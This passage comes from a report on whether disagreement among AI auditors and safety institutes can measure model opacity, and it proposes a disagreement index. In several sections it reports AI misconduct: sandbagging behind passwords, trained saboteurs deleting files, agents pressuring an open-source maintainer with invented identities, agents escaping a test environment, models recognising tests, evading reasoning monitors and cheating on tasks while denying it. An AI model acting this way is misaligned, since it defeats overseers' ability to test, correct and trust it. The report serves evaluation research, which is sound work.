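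The ranking of tools is also changing quickly. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested a small add-on to a model's weights, trained to make the model report behaviours it has learned. On the same collection of models, investigators succeeded 59 percent of the time with the add-on, 53 percent with the next-best method in that comparison, and 44 percent with the best tool that looks inside the model. The add-on's lead over methods that work from outside the model is slight, since the best of these reached 58.0 percent in the AuditBench results.

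Whether access to a model's internals helps a detector seems to depend on how the model hides what it knows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compared detectors that read a model's internals with detectors that use only its behaviour, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two of the models hid their knowledge by giving wrong answers with low confidence, which a behavioural detector can pick up. The internal detector scored 0.89 to the behavioural detector's 0.85 on one of these models, and 0.85 to 0.86 on the other. When a model gave false answers confidently, the behavioural detector's score fell towards 0.5, while the internal detector's stayed high.

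A panel made up only of outside auditors would therefore tend to agree on a wrong conclusion about a confidently deceptive model. Adding an auditor with inside access could create disagreement, which would be useful because it would show that the model's behaviour and internals support different conclusions. An index that compared only auditors with equal access would not capture this disagreement.

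### Decoys and saboteurs

All the models in these games had something to find, but real auditors also have to recognise when a model has nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard this can be. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

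After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few worked answers, and ended with two of the five correct. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

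Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full ability every time. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors could remove sandbagging more reliably than they could detect it.

Because the game had only one auditing team, it provides no measure of disagreement between auditors, but its results suggest where disagreement would have come from. The team's methods contradicted one another throughout, partly because odd habits in the honest models caused false alarms. One group of sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so they looked like weak models. Several outside teams might well have disagreed about the honest models but agreed that the imitators were merely weak, which would make the honest models look more opaque than the imitators.

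Auditing had a much better result in a game with less deceptive models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files, but did not train them to hide the sabotage from auditors. A researcher and an automated auditing agent examined these models and two harmless ones. Within two hours, the researcher had correctly identified all five.

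The agent's report flagged only one saboteur, the one trained on the most egregious sabotage. The other two had been trained on examples meant to be subtle. The researcher and the report therefore disagreed only about the two saboteurs that were harder to spot, as we would expect if disagreement measures opacity. This is weak evidence, because there were only five models and the researcher was reading the agent's transcripts, so the two verdicts were not independent.

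Differences in access also explain little of the disagreement. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage when it summarized single conversations, but it lost this evidence when it condensed about 2,100 conversations into one report. The two models were therefore opaque only to an evaluator that relied on averages.

### Methods that explain the same prediction differently

Auditors can also apply several automatic explanation methods to one model. Many of these methods score how much each input contributed to a prediction, such as how much an applicant's debts counted towards a loan refusal. Two methods can explain the same prediction quite differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into it.

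The interviewees cared about which inputs mattered most, their order and whether each counted for or against the model's decision, so the team defined six measures of agreement. Suppose a model refuses a loan. Method A lists the most important inputs, in order, as debt (for refusal), income (against refusal) and age (for refusal). Method B lists them as debt (against refusal), age (for refusal) and income (against refusal).

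| Measure | What it calculates | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both methods list | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same direction | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings of chosen inputs | 0.5 |
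| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of inputs that both put in the same order | 2/3 |

The same two explanations agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure, and the result also depends on how many inputs are compared. If the example used only the top two inputs, feature agreement would fall from 1 to 1/2, because A lists debt and income while B lists debt and age. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found this sensitivity in language tasks and reduced the disagreement by using the pattern of scores to choose how many inputs to compare.

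Feature agreement needs a correction for chance, just as raw agreement between judges does. In one test, Krishna and colleagues compared the five inputs that each method ranked highest, out of only seven. Two methods that picked five inputs at random would share 71 percent of their picks on average.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models that predict reoffending, credit risk, the topics of news articles and the contents of photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On the reoffending data, disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and they suggest that disagreement may rise with a model's complexity.

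That result fits the idea that disagreement measures opacity, but other results from the study count against it. The methods disagreed even about logistic regression, whose whole formula fits on one line. Some pairs of methods consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, whichever model they were explaining, so much of the disagreement comes from the methods rather than the models.

Explanation methods can disagree even when the model's formula is fully known. Suppose a lender calculates risk as 3 × missed payments + 1 × credit cards, and an applicant has one missed payment and ten cards. The "gradient" method measures how much the score would change if an input rose by one, which gives 3 for missed payments and 1 for cards. "Gradient times input" multiplies these figures by the applicant's actual numbers, which gives 3 for missed payments and 10 for cards. The two methods rank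 the inputs in opposite orders because each correctly measures a different quantity.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between explanation methods to choices built into the methods, such as whether to compare a case with an average input or a blank one. This is now close to the standard account of the problem. The paper also cites a proof that no such method can have every property one might reasonably want. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, which would help readers see when two methods measure different things. By the same reasoning, agreement between two methods is weak confirmation when they are nearly the same calculation under different names.

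Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made consensus between explanation methods part of a model's training objective. There may be good reasons to do that, but a developer who knew that regulators used such agreement as a sign of transparency could train for it.

### Teams with identical data

Differences in results that come purely from evaluators' choices should appear even when everyone has the same complete evidence. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on fellow finance researchers in *Non-Standard Errors*. They gave 164 research teams the same 720 million records of trades in a European stock index future and asked each team to estimate six trends.

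One question was how much market efficiency had changed per year. The median answer was a fall of 1.1 percent, and the middle half of the answers covered a range of 6.7 percentage points, which the researchers call the non-standard error. Ordinary sampling error for a typical team would produce a range of about 3.4 points. One team reported an annual rise of 74,491 percent, so the middle half is a better measure of spread here than the variance, which a single extreme answer can inflate.

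All the teams had equal access to the data, so their results differed because of how they analyzed it. Some measured efficiency by comparing price movements over seconds and minutes, others over days and months, and the two approaches could show opposite trends. Questions that left the teams fewer choices, such as how clients' share of trading had changed, produced less disagreement. Similarly, AI auditors would probably disagree more about whether a model is "aligned" than about how often it refuses a set of requests, because the first question leaves them more choices.

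The teams then received comments from reviewers, saw the five best-rated papers and could revise their answers. The spread of their answers fell by 47 percent over the whole process. The teams may have learned from one another or copied the papers that reviewers liked.

An experiment with AI agents suggests that copying is a serious possibility. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents study six similar questions using the same US trading data. Written reviews from other agents barely changed the spread of results, but seeing the five top-rated reports then greatly reduced it among agents using the same kind of measure. On the question about trading volume, however, 87 percent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to counting shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. These opposite switches make it hard to see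 what either group had learned.

The choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95 percent of the variation in the agents' answers about volume. Agents that counted dollars found volume rising by 6.1 percent a year, and those that counted shares found it falling by 4.6 percent. Gao and Xiao also tried 35 agents built on OpenAI's models, and 34 of them counted shares. The middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points for the Claude agents and 1.7 for the OpenAI agents. If disagreement were the measure of opacity, the same market would be rated about six times as opaque using the Claude agents as using the OpenAI agents.

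AI panels can also miss choices that people make. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, and none used a method based on relative changes, as 58 percent of the human teams had, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) is more reassuring about agents' estimates, which mostly stayed close to the range of human ones, with the disagreements concentrated on a single concept.

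*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that AI analysts reached opposite conclusions even when they were given the same data, hypothesis and exact quantity to estimate. The study covered almost 5,000 runs, and the disagreement remained among those that passed an automated check of their methods.

Analysts whose prompt encouraged them to search hard for supporting results backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than analysts whose prompt called it implausible. Telling analysts only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. For AI audits, this suggests that an evaluator's expectations may matter less than whether someone wants a particular answer from it.

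### The experiment still needed

None of these studies had several equal teams audit a series of models whose opacity the organisers had set in advance. AuditBench comes closest because it includes versions of each behaviour with milder and stronger concealment. But one AI investigator did all the audits, so its runs share the same tendencies. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than flaws that arise naturally.

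A better experiment would plant the same behaviours in copies of one model at four or more levels of concealment, from open to very well hidden. The organisers would grade the concealment themselves, for instance by how often each copy confesses when asked a fixed set of questions. Grading it by how often the auditors failed would make the test circular. The organisers would also include harmless copies with odd habits, like those that misled the team in the sandbagging game.

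Several teams of similar skill would then examine the models separately, with the same access, tools and hours. Each team would give a probability for every behaviour on the same list, which the organisers would write beforehand. The organisers would have to rotate the behaviours among human teams so that each team saw every level of concealment but never the same behaviour twice, because examining one copy would reveal what to look for in another. AI auditors would avoid this problem, but they should come from several companies.

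The teams should also judge something with nothing hidden, such as a fixed set of transcripts with a full scoring guide. How much they disagree on this task would help estimate how much of their disagreement about the models comes from their own choices. Repeating the experiment with deeper access to the same models would show whether disagreement falls when the models are easier to inspect.

The number of levels of concealment matters because disagreement rises and then falls as a behaviour becomes harder to find. Suppose 90 percent of teams find an open behaviour, 50 percent find a partly hidden one and 10 percent find a well-hidden one. Two randomly chosen teams would disagree 18, 50 and 18 percent of the time, respectively. An experiment with only the first two levels would suggest that disagreement increases with opacity, and one with only the last two would suggest that it decreases.

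## Separate public assessments of the same released AI systems

The organisers of an auditing game can check evaluators' findings against what they hid in the model, but no such check exists for a publicly released model. When two bodies publish different conclusions about a released model, readers have to infer the reason from the methods each body reports. So far, the reason has usually been that the two ran different tests.

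### Joint tests by government institutes

The clearest evidence comes from national AI safety and security institutes that tested the same model and then compared their code. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first such exercise. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on school maths problems and a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

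| Institute | Maths, first score | Maths, after debugging | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| Variance of the three scores | 11.5 | 0.8 | 22.2 |

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than six points. They read one another's code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they let the model write. Once they corrected for this, the variance fell to about a fifteenth of its original value. A disagreement index would have recorded a large gain in transparency, even though only the institutes' software had changed.

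The reading scores were further apart, and the difference was not due to a bug. The US team asked the model to reason before answering and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The US and UK scores therefore measure what the model can do with and without this help. Both measurements are legitimate, but the gap between them is very weak evidence of how well anyone understands the model.

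*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports a much larger exercise with AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one half, two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. Both staff at the participating institutes and two LLM judges graded the results.

The better judge disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23 to 41 percent. These rates seem higher than those in the network's previous exercise, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), which tested models in conversation, although the two used different models and tasks.

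Many of the disputes were about what counts as safe. Graders had to decide whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the humans counted as a failure and some LLM judges counted as a pass. In unclear cases, some human graders forced themselves to choose pass or fail, while others marked the case as impossible to assess. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* likewise cites differing opinions about a task and its context as a reason why human and automated verdicts diverge.

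Even the summaries differ on the larger model's pass rate in English, which is 57.1 percent in the Canadian institute's chapter and 60 percent in the French institute's, apparently for the same runs. The institutes may have treated the unassessable cases differently.

The other half of the exercise tested two open models on hacking puzzles. This time the UK, EU and Australian teams first agreed on a common set-up and then changed one feature at a time. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect, so the ten-point effect of instructions in 2024 does not hold generally. Chance mattered more than either change. Each model made ten attempts at each of 79 easier puzzles, and one model solved 45 of them on some attempts but not others, while the second did so on 39. Two testers who each allowed a single attempt could easily disagree about whether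 either model can solve a given puzzle.

The report's detailed analysis finds that more randomness in the model's word choice hurt Model E and not Model F, but its closing recommendations name Model F as the one affected. The detailed results are probably right, but an outsider who read only the recommendations would think the wrong model was affected.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now has ten members, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), and has issued common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). If the members follow it, their scores should differ less often by accident. But the members may also come to share blind spots, and the scores alone would not show whether closer agreement came from these or from fewer accidental differences.

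### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them, but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned. Anthropic judged o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models and found the other three more willing to cooperate with misuse.

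Both companies therefore thought well of o3. The smaller o4-mini did well on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with Claude, and badly on Anthropic's misuse tests, compared with o3, so these results do not necessarily conflict. It also did poorly on OpenAI's scheming tests, which means that OpenAI's tests alone gave mixed results.

OpenAI warned readers against exact comparisons, and its report contains several good reasons for the warning. Each company knew its own models far better than the other's. Both had relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards, so the tests did not measure quite what the public uses. For one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts from people who had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so Claude's high score was partly to be expected. On one jailbreak test, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

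The factual questions show how two careful testers could reach opposite conclusions from the same transcripts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of these questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more things up. In a made-up example, one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. A tester who counts false statements will prefer the first model, and one who counts correct answers will prefer the second.

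eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers as writing that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature."

### Chinese open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers in different countries can examine the same system with equal access. These models should therefore be the best ones for studying disagreement caused by the model itself.

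The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The network company Cisco had tested the original R1 in January 2025 and reported in *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* that attacks succeeded on all 50 of its harmful prompts.

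The two testers agree that R1 was easy to jailbreak, though they used different versions and prompts. They give very different impressions of how unusual that was, mostly because they chose different American models for comparison. A reader of the government's report would conclude that Chinese models are about twelve times as compliant as American ones. In Cisco's test, the attacks also succeeded 96 percent of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 26 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, so a reader could conclude that DeepSeek is barely worse than Meta.

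The government tester also had an interest in the result. The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance in AI. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look more closely at the choice of comparison models.

Comparisons are easier when each tester puts many models through the same procedure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, does this for four models and estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models on help with chemical weapons, but it reports the chance of a jailbreak within one attempt. A dollar cost and a probability can't be combined in one variance. Comparing how the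 two sources rank the models they have both tested would at least remove the difference in units.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview

Scores for the same AI system can differ widely even when they come from a single evaluator. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar game-like environments, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

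If two institutes had each published one of these scores, the gap of almost 30 points would have looked like a serious dispute about what the model can do. The ranking would also have depended on which score readers saw, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up, ahead of Astra's standard run but well behind its adapted run. ARC Prize labelled both runs, so readers can use the adapted score to judge what Astra can do with suitable support and the standard score to compare it more fairly with rivals.

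The case of Claude Mythos Preview has more to do with opacity. In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and limited access to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

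Anthropic and Epoch AI differ partly because "hacking ability" covers both finding a flaw and exploiting it, and Epoch AI's review supports Anthropic's claim much better for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Part of the difference also seems to come from access, since Anthropic could test the model as much as it liked, while Epoch AI relied on what others had published. Epoch AI's "unclear" may mean that the model is not a big improvement at finding flaws, or only that outsiders had not seen the evidence.

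A disagreement index would handle this badly. If it recorded "unclear" as a middling score, Epoch AI would appear to disagree mildly with Anthropic. Epoch AI actually reported that outsiders could not tell, which is a more direct sign of opacity than any gap between two scores. An evaluator's stated uncertainty may often be more informative about opacity than its distance from other evaluators.

### When the developer disputes the test

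Developers sometimes accept a tester's observations but reject their implications. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which it ran seven models 122 times. Zhang (2026) describes the results in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that clearly went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code.

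Anthropic replied that the set-up did not represent any model it had deployed, and OpenAI said it did not reflect ordinary use. The institute had said much the same. It had given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards to find the limits of their abilities, and it saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside the tests.

The parties agreed about the events and mostly about the conditions, but they differed over how much the events should worry people who use the ordinary product. The institute left open whether the agents would behave this way elsewhere, and whether they realised that they were acting on the real world. The developers' objections don't measure these gaps in knowledge about the models.

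### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. Several experts grade the same organisations on the same scale, much as credit raters do. But the index grades companies, not models, and a company can have good whistleblower protection and a badly understood model, or the reverse.

For the Summer 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on seven companies for 33 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A panel of outside experts read the evidence, graded each company from A to F in each area, and gave written reasons. The institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, received an F.

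The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can calculate how much the experts disagreed. On a scale where an A is 4 points and an F is 0, five experts who all give a C produce an average of 2 and a variance of 0. If two give an A, one a C and two an F, the variance is 4, but the average and the published grade are the same.

Publishing each reviewer's grades without names would be an easy improvement, but it still wouldn't measure how opaque the companies are. All the reviewers read the same file, so they all lack the same information, and much of their disagreement would presumably be about how much a safety policy is worth if the company can change it at will.

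### Who gets to assess, and on what terms

Outside testers need the developer's consent, and sometimes a government's, to examine a closed AI model before release, whereas bond raters can at least read a company's published accounts without permission.

Events in September 2026 showed how quickly a panel of evaluators can change. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to the institute. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that a US official described this as standing policy for American companies' models. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a newspaper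 report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

If the British institute tends to be stricter than its American counterpart, measured disagreement would have fallen in September and risen again in October for reasons unrelated to the models.

Developers also choose which private assessors to invite and what to show them. This makes rating shopping and catering possible, since an assessor that wants access to the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Some contracts also let the developer approve the text. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR deserves credit for saying so, because readers of other reports usually can't tell whether such a condition applied.

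Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of what an evaluation report should disclose. They based it on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts, then scored 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025. Each item on the list scored from 0 (omitted) to 2 (fully covered).

| Item | What a report should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which system the auditors tested, for what use, and when the findings will be out of date | 1.25 |
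| Method | How the test works and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could examine, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the auditors, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had | 0.15 |

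The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the testing was. Still, the two lowest-scoring items are the ones a reader most needs to interpret a disagreement. Only 7 of the 20 reports included any information on access and resources, and only 3 included any on integrity, which covers the selection of auditors and conflicts of interest. All three came from developers and mostly described the people hired to provide a human comparison. None of the reports by METR, Apollo Research or the government institutes scored above zero on integrity.

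Staufer and colleagues found that only 8 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies they examined called for disclosure about integrity, and only 2 called for disclosure about access.

Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, counted 449 outside reports between March 2023 and August 2026, with 1,120 separate findings about leading models. Readers lack a way to tell which findings were right. A developer that fixes a reported flaw more or less confirms it, so such responses could partly replace the known answers that auditing games have. But for 154 of the 179 most serious findings, the study found no specific public response from the developer. Some developers may have acted without announcing it, which helps their users but leaves outsiders unable to check the evaluators.

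### Models that recognise a test

These comparisons all assume that a model behaves roughly the same under test as it does elsewhere. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, it may lead all the testers to make the same error.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, described more signs than before that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). OpenAI also reported that the model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. The same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour from a model that more often knows it is being tested, although signs of this awareness don't prove that it changed the model's behaviour.

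An invented example shows what this does to disagreement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of ordinary sessions but in only 1 percent of sessions that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share r of a tester's sessions, that tester will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

0.01 × r + 0.20 × (1 − r)

One institute has realistic tests, which the model recognises as tests half the time, and another has cruder ones, which it recognises 90 percent of the time. They report bad behaviour rates of 10.5 and 2.9 percent, a gap of 7.6 points. The next version of the model behaves just as badly in ordinary use but recognises 90 percent of the first institute's tests and 98 percent of the second's. The institutes now report rates of 2.9 and 1.4 percent.

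The average estimate has fallen from 6.7 to 2.1 percent, further from the true figure of 20 percent. The new version still looks much less opaque, because the gap between the estimates has shrunk by four fifths. Disagreement helped only while one institute's tests could still fool the model fairly often.

More access would not necessarily help because, as Rost points out, even having a model's weights and full training logs does not remove this kind of opacity.

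Testers can also share an error without any awareness on the model's part, if the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Testers who recorded only whether the model had completed the task would agree on a score that was too high.

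Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In the joint exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, some agents apparently realised that their tools were simulated and carried out the harmful task anyway. One agent invented a false identity and filled in an application for a US social security number, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. Graders noticed at least seven cases of such awareness across the two models in English alone. An institute with unconvincing tools could therefore report worse behaviour than one with realistic tools, so evaluation awareness could bias results in either direction.

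## How a disagreement index for AI systems could be built and tested

No published study appears to have calculated a disagreement index for AI systems and tested whether it measures opacity. Henselmans and colleagues came close by counting how often two judges disagreed about each of nine models, but they did this to check the judges. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

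Differences between reported benchmark scores can't serve as an index. 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. In addition, 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them, so readers usually can't tell whether two scores differ because of the model or the set-up. An index would need new data from evaluators who judge the same systems under the same conditions.

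### Collecting the verdicts

The organisers should start with one question that has a numerical answer, such as how many of 1,000 listed requests a particular version of a model will carry out with its normal safeguards on. They should write down how to count borderline cases, because fuller rules removed more than half of the ambiguity in the Reddit moderation study by O'Herlihy and Català. Each question needs its own index because disagreement can vary between questions. The two judges in the study by Henselmans and colleagues disagreed on 2.0 to 3.7 percent of scores for whether a model had good grounds for its claims, but on at most 0.1 percent of scores for whether its arguments were relevant.

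Every evaluator should then get the same version of the system and the same access to it, including the same number of queries and the same computing power, because more queries and computing power can partly substitute for access to the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested lie detectors and found that one trained on 100 transcripts with access to a single internal layer did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 transcripts with no internal access.

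Current practice is far from this. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

Evaluators also need to run their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer assessed its own system and whether the conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. Only robustness assessments give evaluators the private information an index depends on.

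Each evaluator should submit a sealed verdict before seeing anyone else's, and the organisers should publish all the verdicts together. This prevents copying and stops the developer from dropping an unwelcome result. The evaluators should also record the assumptions behind their scores, including what they counted as a failure and how sure they were. The rating agencies' matching AAA grades for CDOs hid large differences in assumptions, and AI reports rarely give enough detail to reveal such differences. Staufer and colleagues gave 20 evaluation reports an average of 0.56 out of 2 for stating their assumptions, and eight of the reports stated none.

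Everyone on the panel must also judge the same set of reference systems, so that the organisers can separate differences in strictness from real disagreement. These systems should range from poor to excellent, and the organisers should plant faults in some of them to check the panel's accuracy as well as its agreement. One could be a simple program with published code, on which a competent panel ought to agree almost completely.

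Finally, each evaluator should judge the same system more than once, with incidental details such as the wording of the instructions varied between runs. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a small pilot in which an AI judge gave identical scores on two runs. This produced a perfect reliability figure, but an equally consistent bad judge would have received the same figure. In the paper's simulations, a judge that always gave the same score for the same wording still gave measurably different scores when the wording changed.

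AI judges can easily repeat an evaluation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score every essay several times, for a total of more than 100,000 scorings, and describes this design as impossible with human raters. Human teams remember what they found last time, so their second verdict is hardly independent of the first. An institute could instead split its staff into two teams that work separately, though few institutes have enough people.

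### Breaking a score into parts

With these data, an analyst can treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system effect + evaluator strictness + system-by-evaluator interaction + repeat noise

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains how to estimate such parts using generalisability theory, a method for working out how far a result would hold with other raters or tests.

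The system effect is how much better or worse than average the panel as a whole rates a system. It includes whatever the evaluators agree on, including any mistake they all make. An evaluator's strictness affects its scores for every system alike, so it gives no information about a particular one. Repeat noise is how much an evaluator's score changes when it judges the same system again. Some of this noise may come from erratic behavior by the system, but anyone can measure that by running the system more times, so such a system is risky without being opaque.

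The interaction between evaluator and system appears when one evaluator consistently scores a system higher than that evaluator's usual habits would predict, and another scores it lower. Only this part of the disagreement consists of lasting differences of opinion about a particular system, so only this part can bear on opacity.

Suppose evaluators A, B and C score systems from 0 to 10. On the reference systems, A scores 1 point below the panel's average, B matches it, and C scores 1 point above it. Subtracting these offsets from their scores for two new systems, X and Z, gives the corrected scores.

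| | A | B | C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset on reference systems | −1 | 0 | +1 | |
| X, raw scores | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| X, corrected scores | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Z, raw scores | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Z, corrected scores | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Systems X and Z both have a raw variance of 1, but differences in the evaluators' usual strictness explain all the disagreement about X. For Z, the harshest evaluator gave the highest score and the most lenient gave the lowest, so correcting for strictness increases the measured disagreement.

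If repeated runs show that noise has a variance of 1, then 3 of Z's 4 points remain as interaction. If each score were the average of four runs, the deduction for noise would be 0.25. For X, subtracting 1 from 0 gives −1, which is impossible for a true variance. An analyst can report this as zero but should keep the negative figure when averaging over many systems, because dropping it would make the average too high. With only one run and no other estimate of the noise, the analyst could not tell how much of Z's 4 points was noise.

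The offsets also contain errors. If each offset came from single scores on four reference systems, with the same noise and no real disagreement about those systems, its error variance would be 1/4, and the analyst should deduct another 0.25.

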